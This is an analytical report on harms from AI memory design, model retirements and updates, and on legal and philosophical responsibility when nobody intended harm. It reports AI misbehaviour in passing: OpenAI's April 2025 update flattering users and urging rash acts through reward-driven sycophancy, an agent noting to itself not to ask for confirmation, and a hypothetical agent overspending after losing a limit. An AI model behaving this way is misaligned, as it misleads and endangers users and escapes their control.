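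Xu and colleagues built a prototype called FENCE, which detects conversations in categories the user has chosen and keeps them out of memory. The assistant can still use the information in the current conversation. Fifteen people compared FENCE with ordinary memory controls, and 12 found it easier to understand what the system would remember with FENCE. With the ordinary controls, only three found the page for managing memories, and seven asked the chatbot to forget. The sample is small and each session lasted about an hour, but the results for the ordinary controls suggest that a delete button in the settings offers little protection.

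FENCE protects all 15 categories by default. A product that applied the same rule to safety summaries would block most of them. Better software can't settle whether to honor a user's wish to be forgotten when the user may be in danger, so the product maker has to decide.

OpenAI's position has changed. It said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, an early announcement of the memory feature, that it was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. Safety summaries record highly sensitive information even when the user hasn't asked.

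Forgetting is also less complete than users may think. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. According to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may also keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety reasons, though the chat stays out of the user's history unless the user saves it. And a company can't always keep its promises about deletion. In 2025, a court in a case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to retain consumer chats, which it did for a time while fighting the order.

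In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated*, DeChant (2025) proposes four rules for an agent's memories of past events: users should be able to understand them, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The last rule would prevent an agent from rewriting a narrow permission as a broad one, but not from interpreting an accurate transcript too broadly. The deletion rule is difficult to apply to safety summaries, because a person in crisis could delete the note that would have prompted a careful reply. But a note that the person can't delete is a secret file on their mental health, or close to one.

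### Comparing forgetting with the alternatives

A system that keeps no memory between sessions is not defective for that reason alone. Anyone who calls it badly designed has to name a better design and count the harms that design would add, much as courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed.

In the case of the man with the dog, a critic could propose keeping every conversation, letting the assistant write general notes, or keeping short, dated safety notes. The first two would extend the risks of leaks and misapplied notes to all his other conversations. Short safety notes seem the best of these options, because he could die if the assistant misses a warning, while a mistaken warning would usually lead only to an unnecessary question about how he is. The case for them would be weaker if a note could lead to a call to the police, but as of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz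 knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement.

The agent that learned not to ask for confirmation, by contrast, should forget the permission when the chore ends and ask again next time. Remembering it saves the user a few seconds per task, but misapplying it could cost more than a million dollars.

The warfarin case is the easiest one for the critic to argue. The woman mentioned the drug in the same conversation, which was still on her screen, so keeping that line would have used a few tokens and barely affected her privacy. Whether to remember it for months is harder to decide, because she may stop taking the drug, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that outdated memories sometimes override a correction in the current conversation. The assistant could store the fact with its date, show it to her, and ask whether it is still true before giving advice that depends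 on it.

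## When the model behind a product is changed: who is harmed, and how badly?

Replacing the model behind a product can harm people even if the product keeps every transcript and saved note. Some users lose a companion, and some businesses find that software built around the old model's behavior no longer works. The new model may also be dangerous in ways the old one was not. Evidence of these harms depends largely on who leaves a record. Grieving users write posts and programmers save dated changes to their code, but someone who acts on a flattering chatbot's bad advice may leave no trace.

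### The change to Replika

Replika is an AI companion app, and about half of its users treat the companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and also removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak and sudden rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. Neither the regulator, which wanted to protect children, nor the company, which wanted to comply, intended this harm.

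*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, 3,072 from the month before the change and 9,721 from the weeks after it. Software sorted the posts by sentiment. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Because people posted four times as often after the change, the share of negative posts is a better measure, and it rose by 11 percentage points. That share fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points around a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the rise.

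The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) for these two comparisons were 1.84 and 1.87. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. But the team compared days rather than people, so these values show that the mood of the forums changed sharply, and we can infer little from them about how badly a typical user suffered.

Posts with phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" increased from 4 to 63, a fivefold rise in their share of all posts, from 0.13% to 0.65%. The team read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 of those described losing it altogether. The software was less reliable on happy posts, many of which were ironic.

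Forum posts can't prove that the update caused the distress, so the team also ran experiments. In one, 320 users of AI companions imagined an update and then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn their original companion.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| The companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

Coldness explained about a third of the variation in these scores. The option to go back reduced mourning by 12 points when the companion had turned cold (*d* = 0.44). When nothing had changed, the same option doubled the mourning score, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

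Another experiment, with 302 users, tested reactions to imagined improvements. People who imagined that their companion now understood language better had an average mourning score of 21, compared with 14 for no change (*d* = 0.36). The average was 40 when the improvement let the companion talk to thousands of people at once and love hundreds of them (*d* = 1.01). An update that engineers consider an upgrade could therefore upset users.

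The experiments asked people to imagine a loss, and people may misjudge how they would react. The forum data cover a real loss but come from the most devoted users. Both show distress, so the update probably did distress many people. The team did not follow individual users or examine medical records, so the number it made seriously ill is unknown.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

Companion apps advertise companionship, whereas ChatGPT is a general assistant. Many of its users still became attached to GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

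On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch event, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying users. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the product could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

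OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an OpenAI post from the previous year, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and 0.1% of that would be half a million. OpenAI also acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some users, so by then it foresaw at least part of the harm.

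The company did not change programmers' access on the day of the announcement, but on 17 February it removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the name programmers used to reach the version in ChatGPT. According to Wu, OpenAI has not released a fixed copy of that later version, so even users who could write their own chat program could not get the same model back.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief caused by attachment rather than as a rational judgement about lost capability. The protesters' posts only partly support this. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the week around the first withdrawal. About 27% expressed attachment, 13% described dependence on the model for work, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used GPT-4o as a partner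 in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

Lai thinks the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. But the sample is small, and someone who writes "forced" is likely to write about rights anyway, so this is weak evidence that a gentler withdrawal would have calmed people.

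Wu's study covers a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts in 38 languages. A language model sorted the posts. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons. Wu has only partly checked the sorting against human judgement, so these percentages are provisional.

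Protesters made specific demands in 27,560 posts. In 46% of these, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% they wanted access to the model. They asked for compensation or another remedy for their loss in only 1%. Money might therefore do little for most of these users, even if a court awarded it.

### How much the posts can prove

Posts by people who chose to complain are good evidence that a harm exists and of what it is like, but poor evidence of how common it is. The posts in Wu's dataset came from 6,270 accounts. If one in ten people the change hurt posted under the hashtag, about 63,000 were hurt; if one in a thousand did, more than six million were. Some who posted may have lost very little, which would lower both figures.

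Severity is equally hard to judge. Lai warns that people write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage. But someone in a severe depression may not post at all. *Scientific American* describes a similar selection problem in research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. The researcher, Jaime Banks, asked on a forum for users to talk to, and dozens got in touch. The magazine reports that many were in deep grief but did not believe the chatbot was a person. Banks summed up their view as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

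Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, looked for patterns in such accounts. The MIT Media Lab team collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities and used a language model to find accounts of users losing or leaving a companion. The model flagged 86,551 posts, but that count is unreliable. When the researchers read 500 random posts themselves, only 10% were on the subject, which suggests a total of about 31,000. They based their conclusions on a close analysis of roughly 800 posts.

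In the study, people reacted very differently to similar changes, depending on what they thought had happened to their companion. Users who thought it was intact but trapped behind the company's new restrictions kept trying to rescue it by loading old conversations into new products or searching for ways around the safeguards. One described repeatedly rebuilding a companion from archives and losing her again: "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." People who believed the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who had ended the relationship themselves showed the most closure.

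People who choose to end a relationship with a chatbot are probably more ready to leave, so the choice itself may not explain why they coped better. The difference therefore doesn't show that users should always decide when the relationship ends. Likewise, accepting that a companion has gone may not be what helps people cope, since those who are coping well may find it easier to accept.

A company could get much better evidence than any of these studies provides. If it withdrew a model from randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart, and surveyed all of them throughout, the users who still had the model would provide a fair comparison with those who had lost it. The survey would also reach people who never post.

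### Work that depended on the old model

In an early warning about changed models, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on programming problems and found that the share of answers that ran directly as code had fallen from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at programming, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected that much of the fall came from a change in formatting. The June version often put marks around its code so that a chat window would display it neatly, and the test counted such answers as failures even if the code was correct.

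The objection is right about GPT-4's ability, but a product that fed each answer straight into another program would still have broken in June, however good the code was. When other work depends on a model's output, an otherwise harmless change of style can do as much damage as a loss of skill.

Developers also retire models, and then every request to the old model fails. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines how programmers respond. Kim searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved a project away from a retired model or service, and found 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

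After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date. Two people read a sample of these late migrations and judged only 40% to be repairs to working products, so clear repairs made up about a third of all migrations (0.82 × 0.40 = 0.33). Another 45% of the sample looked like planned changes with no mention of a fault, and most of the rest were tidying. Only 27% of the late fixes came within a month of the shutdown.

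The readers found silent failures, in which the software hid the error, in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%). Because the sample is small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 13%. Some products gave the user an apologetic chat message or an empty result, and one tool for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In these cases the developer's service had reported that the model was gone, but the product maker's own code turned the report into something that looked like an answer.

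The 8% probably understates the problem, because Kim could count a silent failure only if a programmer eventually noticed it, fixed it and described the fix.

Most of the repairs took little work. Projects that only sent prompts to a model typically added 6 lines of code, although those that had trained their own version of a model added nearly 700. More worryingly, only 4.5% of the programmers' notes mentioned tests comparing the new model's behaviour with the old one's. Most teams apparently changed the model's name in their code without making this comparison, so a replacement that gave slightly different medical or financial answers could go unnoticed.

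Kim's evidence is better than the evidence on grief because the shutdown dates are public and programmers save their changes whether or not they are upset. But it comes from public code and can't show what happened to the people who used the broken products.

### An update that made the model flatter people

On 25 April 2025, four months before it first withdrew GPT-4o, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health and encourage emotional over-reliance or risky behaviour.

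The company had not caught the problem before release. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the earlier version back by the next day, and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *30th April 2025*). The Decoder adds that training had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on such ratings learns to agree. OpenAI wanted answers people would find helpful, and nobody there wanted the model to encourage rash decisions.

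Goal-centred theories of alignment explain this case well. The fault lay in what training had rewarded, much like the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had described nine years earlier. The harness worked properly and no text went missing, so someone who looked only at the harness would have found nothing to repair. The system view is also useful for asking why the tests before release did not reveal the fault.

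The update put many people at risk within a few days. If the flattery had led just one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users into a serious mistake, 5,000 people would have been affected. That rate is invented, and some of those users would not have opened ChatGPT before OpenAI restored the old version. Nobody seems to have counted the people the update harmed. Most complaints were about its tone, and users who enjoyed the agreement had little reason to complain.

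*2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) notes that the GPT-4o in ChatGPT had already received five major updates since its launch. The model that users mourned in August was therefore a series of models under one name. Most of these users had apparently accepted the earlier changes or not noticed them. This fits the Replika experiments, in which people mourned most when a change altered the relationship.

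### Two groups of victims

While some users were begging OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, others blamed it for serious harm, some in lawsuits. Wu reports that OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. A member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Yet one user in Lai's study wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression.

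These groups may overlap. A person who relies on a chatbot every night might be at risk both from its bad advice and from losing it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study that included Japanese users' reactions, points out that strong attachment makes a model harder to withdraw. Companies may keep an older model running to avoid a backlash, even when it has known safety weaknesses that can put users at risk.

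A company that plans to retire a model must decide how long to wait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500,000 people still use the model, that continued use seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each month, and that a sudden withdrawal would seriously harm one in 20,000. Withdrawing the model today would harm 25 people. Waiting six months would harm 30, so the delay would be a mistake even if the eventual withdrawal then harmed nobody. If continued use were ten times safer, waiting would harm 3 people, and it would be worthwhile if it prevented even a fifth of the harm from withdrawal.

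Nobody has measured either rate for GPT-4o, so we cannot say whether OpenAI kept the model too long or withdrew it too soon. The delay from August to February gave most users time to move to newer models, so fewer people lost it. Those who remained were probably the most attached.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as harming its user if the user ends up worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with one designed more responsibly. On this definition, OpenAI could have been right to retire GPT-4o and still have harmed the users who grieved, because a better product would have discouraged such dependence or prepared people for its end. Critics sometimes reply that ending an unhealthy attachment isn't a harm, but the definition shifts the question from the day of the withdrawal to the months in which the attachment formed.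 The paper proposes hypotheses and doesn't report measurements.

### Notice, continued access and gradual transition

People who used these models as companions received much less warning than programmers did. The last column gives Kim's uncorrected figures, which cover only software.

| What ended | Main users | Notice | Migrations after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role play, 2023 | App users | None | Not applicable |
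| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | ChatGPT users | None | Not applicable |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | ChatGPT users | 15 days | Not applicable |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Programmers | 62 days | 97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | Programmers | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | Programmers | 183 days | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | Programmers | 365 days | 14% |

Kim concludes that longer notice is the policy most clearly associated with fewer late migrations. The result depends heavily on the Assistants API, a service for building agents, whose users had a year's notice. Programmers had to rewrite code rather than change a name to move away from it, which may have made them plan ahead. With about six months' notice, the share of late migrations varied from 59% to 97%, so six months does not seem reliably better than two.

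A firm shutdown date may matter too. Google published an "earliest" shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash and later postponed the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Programmers moved about 23 to 29 projects off the model each week, with no rush before either date. Warnings also have to reach someone who can act on them, and an email to the contractor who first set up an account may not. Kim therefore suggests putting the warning in the service's replies to the running program.

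It is less clear whether notice reduces grief. One user in Lai's study regretted having had no chance to say goodbye, which two weeks' notice would have provided. But in Wu's data, protest peaked around the February retirement, which was announced in advance, rather than around the unannounced August withdrawal. The movement had also had six months to grow by February, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of notice.

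Requiring notice before a model is changed can be dangerous when that model is causing harm. A strict 60-day notice rule would have kept the sycophantic update running until late June. Any duty to give notice therefore needs an exception for urgent safety problems, and OpenAI's promise to programmers already has one.

Continued access has the best experimental support as a remedy for loss. The option to return reduced imagined mourning from 51 to 39, though it remained higher than when nothing changed. Replika used this remedy in March 2023, when it let people who had joined before 1 February return to the old version. Limiting the offer to existing users was sensible because it prevented new attachments to a version the company had tried to abandon, but it leaves the old risks with the people who are already most attached.

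The MIT team's findings suggest a further risk, since the users who kept trying to undo a loss were the ones who thought it was reversible. This doesn't contradict the experiment, because a button that restores the old companion is very different from a vague hope that the company will relent. OpenAI may have encouraged such hope when it restored GPT-4o after a protest, only to retire it six months later. A company that restores a model temporarily should probably announce the retirement date at the same time.

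Knox and colleagues mention stronger guarantees, such as insurance to pay for keeping a companion running, or a contract that obliges the company to publish the code if it closes. These would protect people if the company went bankrupt, but they would be a poor remedy for a model like the April version of GPT-4o, because nobody could withdraw it once copies were in circulation.

A gradual transition keeps both versions available for a limited time. OpenAI offers this mainly to organisations. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their own custom chatbots until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after other users lost it. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar option to keep selected older models for a while after an upgrade. This is useful for software because a team can send the same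 requests to both models and compare the answers before switching.

If the old and new models were both available for a while, attached users could get to know the new one and choose when to leave the old one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed screens for this kind of ending. In one, the companion appears as a cloud, invites the user to end the relationship and reviews what they have practised for friendships with people. A user who has just lost a confidant might find the cloud's cheerfulness insulting. The team presents the screens as prototypes for discussion, not as a proven treatment.

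The same gradual approach can limit the danger from a new version. If OpenAI had released the April update to 1% of users for the first few days, it would have exposed about 5 million people instead of up to 500 million. That would have helped only if the company had looked directly for bad advice and reckless encouragement, because the update was trained on what people liked and the first users might well have rated it highly.

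## Whether anyone is to blame when nobody meant harm

Nobody wanted anyone to be harmed in the warfarin case or by OpenAI's flattering update. But people can deserve blame for harm they didn't want. They may have known it would happen, ignored a risk they suspected, or missed something a careful person would have noticed.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an agent that orders office supplies. To save money, its product manager has the harness compact long conversations into very short summaries. An administrator at one customer tells the agent to ask her before it buys anything over $100, but the summary leaves out her instruction. A colleague then asks for a new chair. The agent orders one for $400, and returning it costs the customer $50.

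### Four states of mind behind one decision

The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, ranks culpable states of mind as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The manager could have made the same decision with any of these states of mind.

| State of mind | What it would mean for the product manager |
|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants customers to lose their spending limits, because the company earns a commission on every order |
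| Knowledge | His tests show that summaries drop the limits, so he is practically certain that some customers will lose money, though he would be glad if none did |
| Recklessness | An engineer has warned him of a serious risk, and he releases the product without looking into it |
| Negligence | The danger never occurs to him, but a careful manager would have checked what the summaries keep |
| None of these | He tests realistic sessions and the limits survive, but a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed later removes one |

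One way to tell purpose from knowledge is to ask whether the plan would have failed if the harm had not happened. If a summary keeps the limit, a manager who wants the commission is disappointed, but a manager who only wants short summaries is not. Only the first manager intends the harm, so harm without intent covers everything from near-certain knowledge to complete innocence.

Scale makes knowledge hard to separate from recklessness. Suppose each compaction has a 0.3% chance of leading to a forbidden purchase. The manager can reasonably expect a given customer to be fine, but over a million compactions he should expect about 3,000 such purchases. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a law article on AI and intent, points out that tort law can treat people as intending a harm if they knew with substantial certainty that it would result. If courts applied this to statistical certainty,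 nearly every mass-market product would involve intentional wrongs, because a company that sells enough kitchen knives knows some buyers will cut themselves. It seems better to ask whether the manager had a good enough reason to accept the risk.

A reckless manager consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent one should have been aware of it but wasn't. The same decision can therefore become more blameworthy over time. In early 2025, a manager might not have thought about lost instructions. By December 2026, he could have read about Summer Yue's deleted emails and Chen's experiments on compaction. Gervais and Nay expect courts to judge more deployments under a recklessness standard as such evidence accumulates. They also discuss wilful blindness, a doctrine under which deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as having it. A manager who cancels a test of the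 summaries because the results might look bad in court is in a worse position than one who never thought of testing them.

The case against the administrator is weaker. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that negligence is hard to apply to users of AI agents, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt and the user can't foresee them all. Negligence could become easier to apply as the dangers become common knowledge. But the administrator gave a clear instruction and had no way to see that the summary had dropped it.

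### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that certain machines would leave nobody to blame at all. His argument covers moral and legal responsibility together:

1. We can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal working and the manufacturer answers for defects.
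3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, in response to surroundings that the manufacturer can't foresee.
4. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or prevent a particular harmful action by such a machine, and it would be unjust to blame them for it.
5. Society will not give up learning machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody can justly answer.

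One of his examples is a set of lifts that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually minimize overall waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait.

Matthias's argument doesn't fit the warfarin case. He contrasts learning machines with traditional software, in which a programmer writes every statement and can find and correct every error. He thinks we can rightly blame that programmer for whatever the machine does wrong. A rule that deletes the oldest messages is traditional software. Its programmer could have worked out, without running it, that a medical fact in the first message would eventually be deleted.

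Compaction is a harder case because a model writes the summary, and nobody can predict exactly what a particular summary will omit. Matthias regards neural networks as black boxes even after training, so he would probably see some loss of control here. But the manager sets a policy for all summaries rather than deciding on each one, and he can measure how often they lose a spending limit. Matthias dismisses such statistics because a 97% success rate doesn't guarantee that a given lift will work. That objection matters only if the manager had to foresee the individual error. He is at fault for his policy if he knew, or could have found out, that it would lose too many instructions.

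Agents with memory come closer to what Matthias had in mind. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the agent that wrote itself a note not to ask for confirmation had learned a new rule while working, much as the lifts did, but the rule was a line of plain text that somebody could have read and corrected. Matthias considers this an advantage of older AI systems, which store their knowledge as explicit rules.

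The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users fits his argument even better, because the flattery emerged from training and no engineer wrote it. Yet people at OpenAI chose what to reward and which tests to run, and they approved the release.

*Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) describes the most obvious reply to Matthias, that whoever deploys an unpredictable machine can answer for the decision to use it. Defenders of such machines usually respond that society would lose a lot by refusing to use them. This is a fair point about a cancer-screening system whose errors nobody can eliminate, but it does little to excuse the office-supplies company, which could have kept both its agent and its compaction by storing the spending limits separately.

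Matthias also allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly warning of their dangers in the manual. So even he could fault a company that shows users their whole conversation while the model receives only part of it.

### Gaps other than blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that these gaps can also arise in systems that don't learn. A large bureaucracy, for example, can produce a bad result that no official could have predicted or prevented. Their account is therefore more relevant to harnesses than Matthias's.

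The gap Matthias described is in culpability, where nobody deserves blame for the harm. It is small in the office-supplies case because the manager could have tested the summaries.

A gap in moral accountability arises when people can't explain their actions to those affected. Suppose the administrator asks the company why its agent ignored her. If the company uses summaries that the developer encrypts, nobody at the company can check whether the summary the agent received included her limit. If the customer were a city council instead of a company, there would also be a gap in public accountability, because officials couldn't explain the purchase to taxpayers.

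Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. A gap opens when the people involved don't realise they have this duty, or are unable or unmotivated to carry it out. This gap is probably the most serious of the four when text is dropped, because a developer's model team and a product maker's harness team can each regard lost instructions as the other's job. It is also the easiest to close, since a company can assign the job to someone.

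Some philosophers think this problem is overstated. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people still disagree about what it means for AI. Their reply also applies to compaction, because there is no agreed standard for what a summary must keep.

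In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to responsible people, we can blame them and there is no gap. If we can't, and a machine is not a fitting subject for blame, then nobody deserves blame and there is still no gap.

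Tigard's conclusion seems right for most harms of this class because they can be traced to somebody who chose the truncation rule, the summary length or the date of the version swap. His argument is less satisfying when a harm can't be traced to anyone's choice. It implies that injured people's anger has no proper target, which may be true, but it gives them no explanation and no assurance that the same thing won't happen to someone else.

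Tigard notes, as Vallor and Vierkant report, that we already hold people accountable for dogs that bite, and that we can demand that AI systems do better in future. Vallor and Vierkant agree with him that responsibility takes more than knowledge and control, since people often misunderstand their own reasons for acting and still answer for what they do. But they think he is too optimistic, because holding people responsible improves them partly by making them vulnerable to those they have hurt, whose resentment they care about. A company that divides its work among many people shields most of them from that resentment. The engineer who set the truncation rule will never meet the woman who took warfarin, and may never learn that anyone was hurt.

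### Many hands and the nearest human

Suppose several people contributed to the purchase of the chair. The developer trained its model to write concise summaries, and the product manager asked for even shorter ones. A tester tried only short sessions, which never triggered compaction. The administrator typed her limit into the conversation instead of the settings page, and her colleague didn't mention it when he asked for the chair. Any of them might have saved the $50 by choosing differently, but nobody did anything outrageous. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is common in computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that accidents in this field seldom have a single cause.

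People can be to blame for harm nobody meant, because several of them can each be somewhat careless. Blame is harder to assign when everyone acted reasonably on what they knew. Perhaps the tester knew that nobody had tried long sessions and the manager knew that customers set spending limits, but neither knew what the other did. Gervais and Nay point out that courts trying a corporation for a crime sometimes combine the knowledge of several employees and attribute it to the corporation. A company can then be at fault even if no individual is. This approach helps less when the missing knowledge belongs to a different company, as it may when the developer and the product maker are separate.

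The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum included many hands among four barriers to accountability in a 1996 essay on computerised societies, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) have since revisited all four. The other three also apply to dropped text:

- **Bugs.** Developers shrug off errors by presenting them as unavoidable. A product maker may describe lost instructions as a limitation of context windows, but the size of a window doesn't determine which text the harness removes first.
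- **The computer as scapegoat.** People shift blame to the machine as if it were a moral agent. "The agent forgot" is a natural thing to say, but it hides the fact that somebody decided what text the agent would receive.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim the rights and profits of owning software without accepting liability for the harm it does.

These barriers make it harder to hold people to account. They are not evidence that the people are innocent.

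When blame doesn't reach a system's designers, it can fall on whoever was closest to the system. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in Elish's version a person takes the damage and the technology's reputation survives. Summer Yue called the result her own rookie mistake even though she had told her agent to wait for approval. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* applies the idea to AI in caregiving, and observes that this can happen without negligence, when a system works as designed and a particular person's need goes unnoticed.

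An experiment with mock jurors suggests how blame might move in this way. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to each judge two accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data or a harmful weight-loss plan. Participants divided the fault for each accident among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

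At first, 36% of participants gave some of the blame to the AI. When they had to reassign it, they often shifted blame to the victim or the user. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the relevant judgments, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is too wide to show how common the effect is, but blaming the AI may reduce a victim's compensation even if only a little of that blame shifts to the victim. A victim with a $100,000 loss whom the jury finds 1% at fault can still recover $99,000 under comparative negligence, but gets nothing under contributory negligence.

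Sometimes the nearest human deserves part of the blame. Yue, for instance, is an expert who chose to trust the agent with her real inbox. She is in a moral crumple zone only if she takes more blame than her control over the agent warrants. Most users have much less knowledge and control than she had.

### Judging a system that has no intentions

Many legal rules make liability depend on a person's state of mind, so a company might escape them by giving an employee's work to an AI. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to prevent this by holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use the AI to objective standards of care. These standards compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking.

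Ayres and Balkin argue that lawmakers have good reason to consider a person's actual state of mind when that person's freedom is at stake. For example, people might stay silent if they could be taken to court for an innocent mistake. Current AI programs have no freedom to protect, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

Their approach suits harm without intent because the customer would have to show that a reasonable company would have designed the product differently, not that anyone wanted the limit to disappear or that the agent had any particular goal. Ayres and Balkin also hold that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI in place of a person, so if a firm would be responsible for a human purchasing assistant who forgot the limit, it should be responsible for the agent too. Nor, in their view, does a warning excuse careless design. A line in the terms of service saying that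 the product may shorten long conversations would not protect the company if it could easily have kept the limit.

The approach can also count against users. Ayres and Balkin, writing about defamation, expect people who ask a model for damaging claims about someone to check the answers before publishing them, because reasonable people know that models make things up. As compaction becomes better known, a court might expect an administrator to put a spending limit in the settings. That would be fair only if the product maker had told her that the settings survive compaction but the conversation may not.

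Gervais and Nay would instead let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They don't claim that AI has a mind; courts regularly attribute intentions to corporations, which don't have minds either. They propose five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky or vulnerable the setting is. Their approach is meant to stop each company involved from using the system's autonomy as an excuse.

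Gervais and Nay disagree with Ayres and Balkin less than it sounds. Both articles put the responsibility on people and companies, never on the AI itself. Gervais and Nay call the view that AI can't have intentions misguided and cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of it, but Ayres and Balkin would also presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

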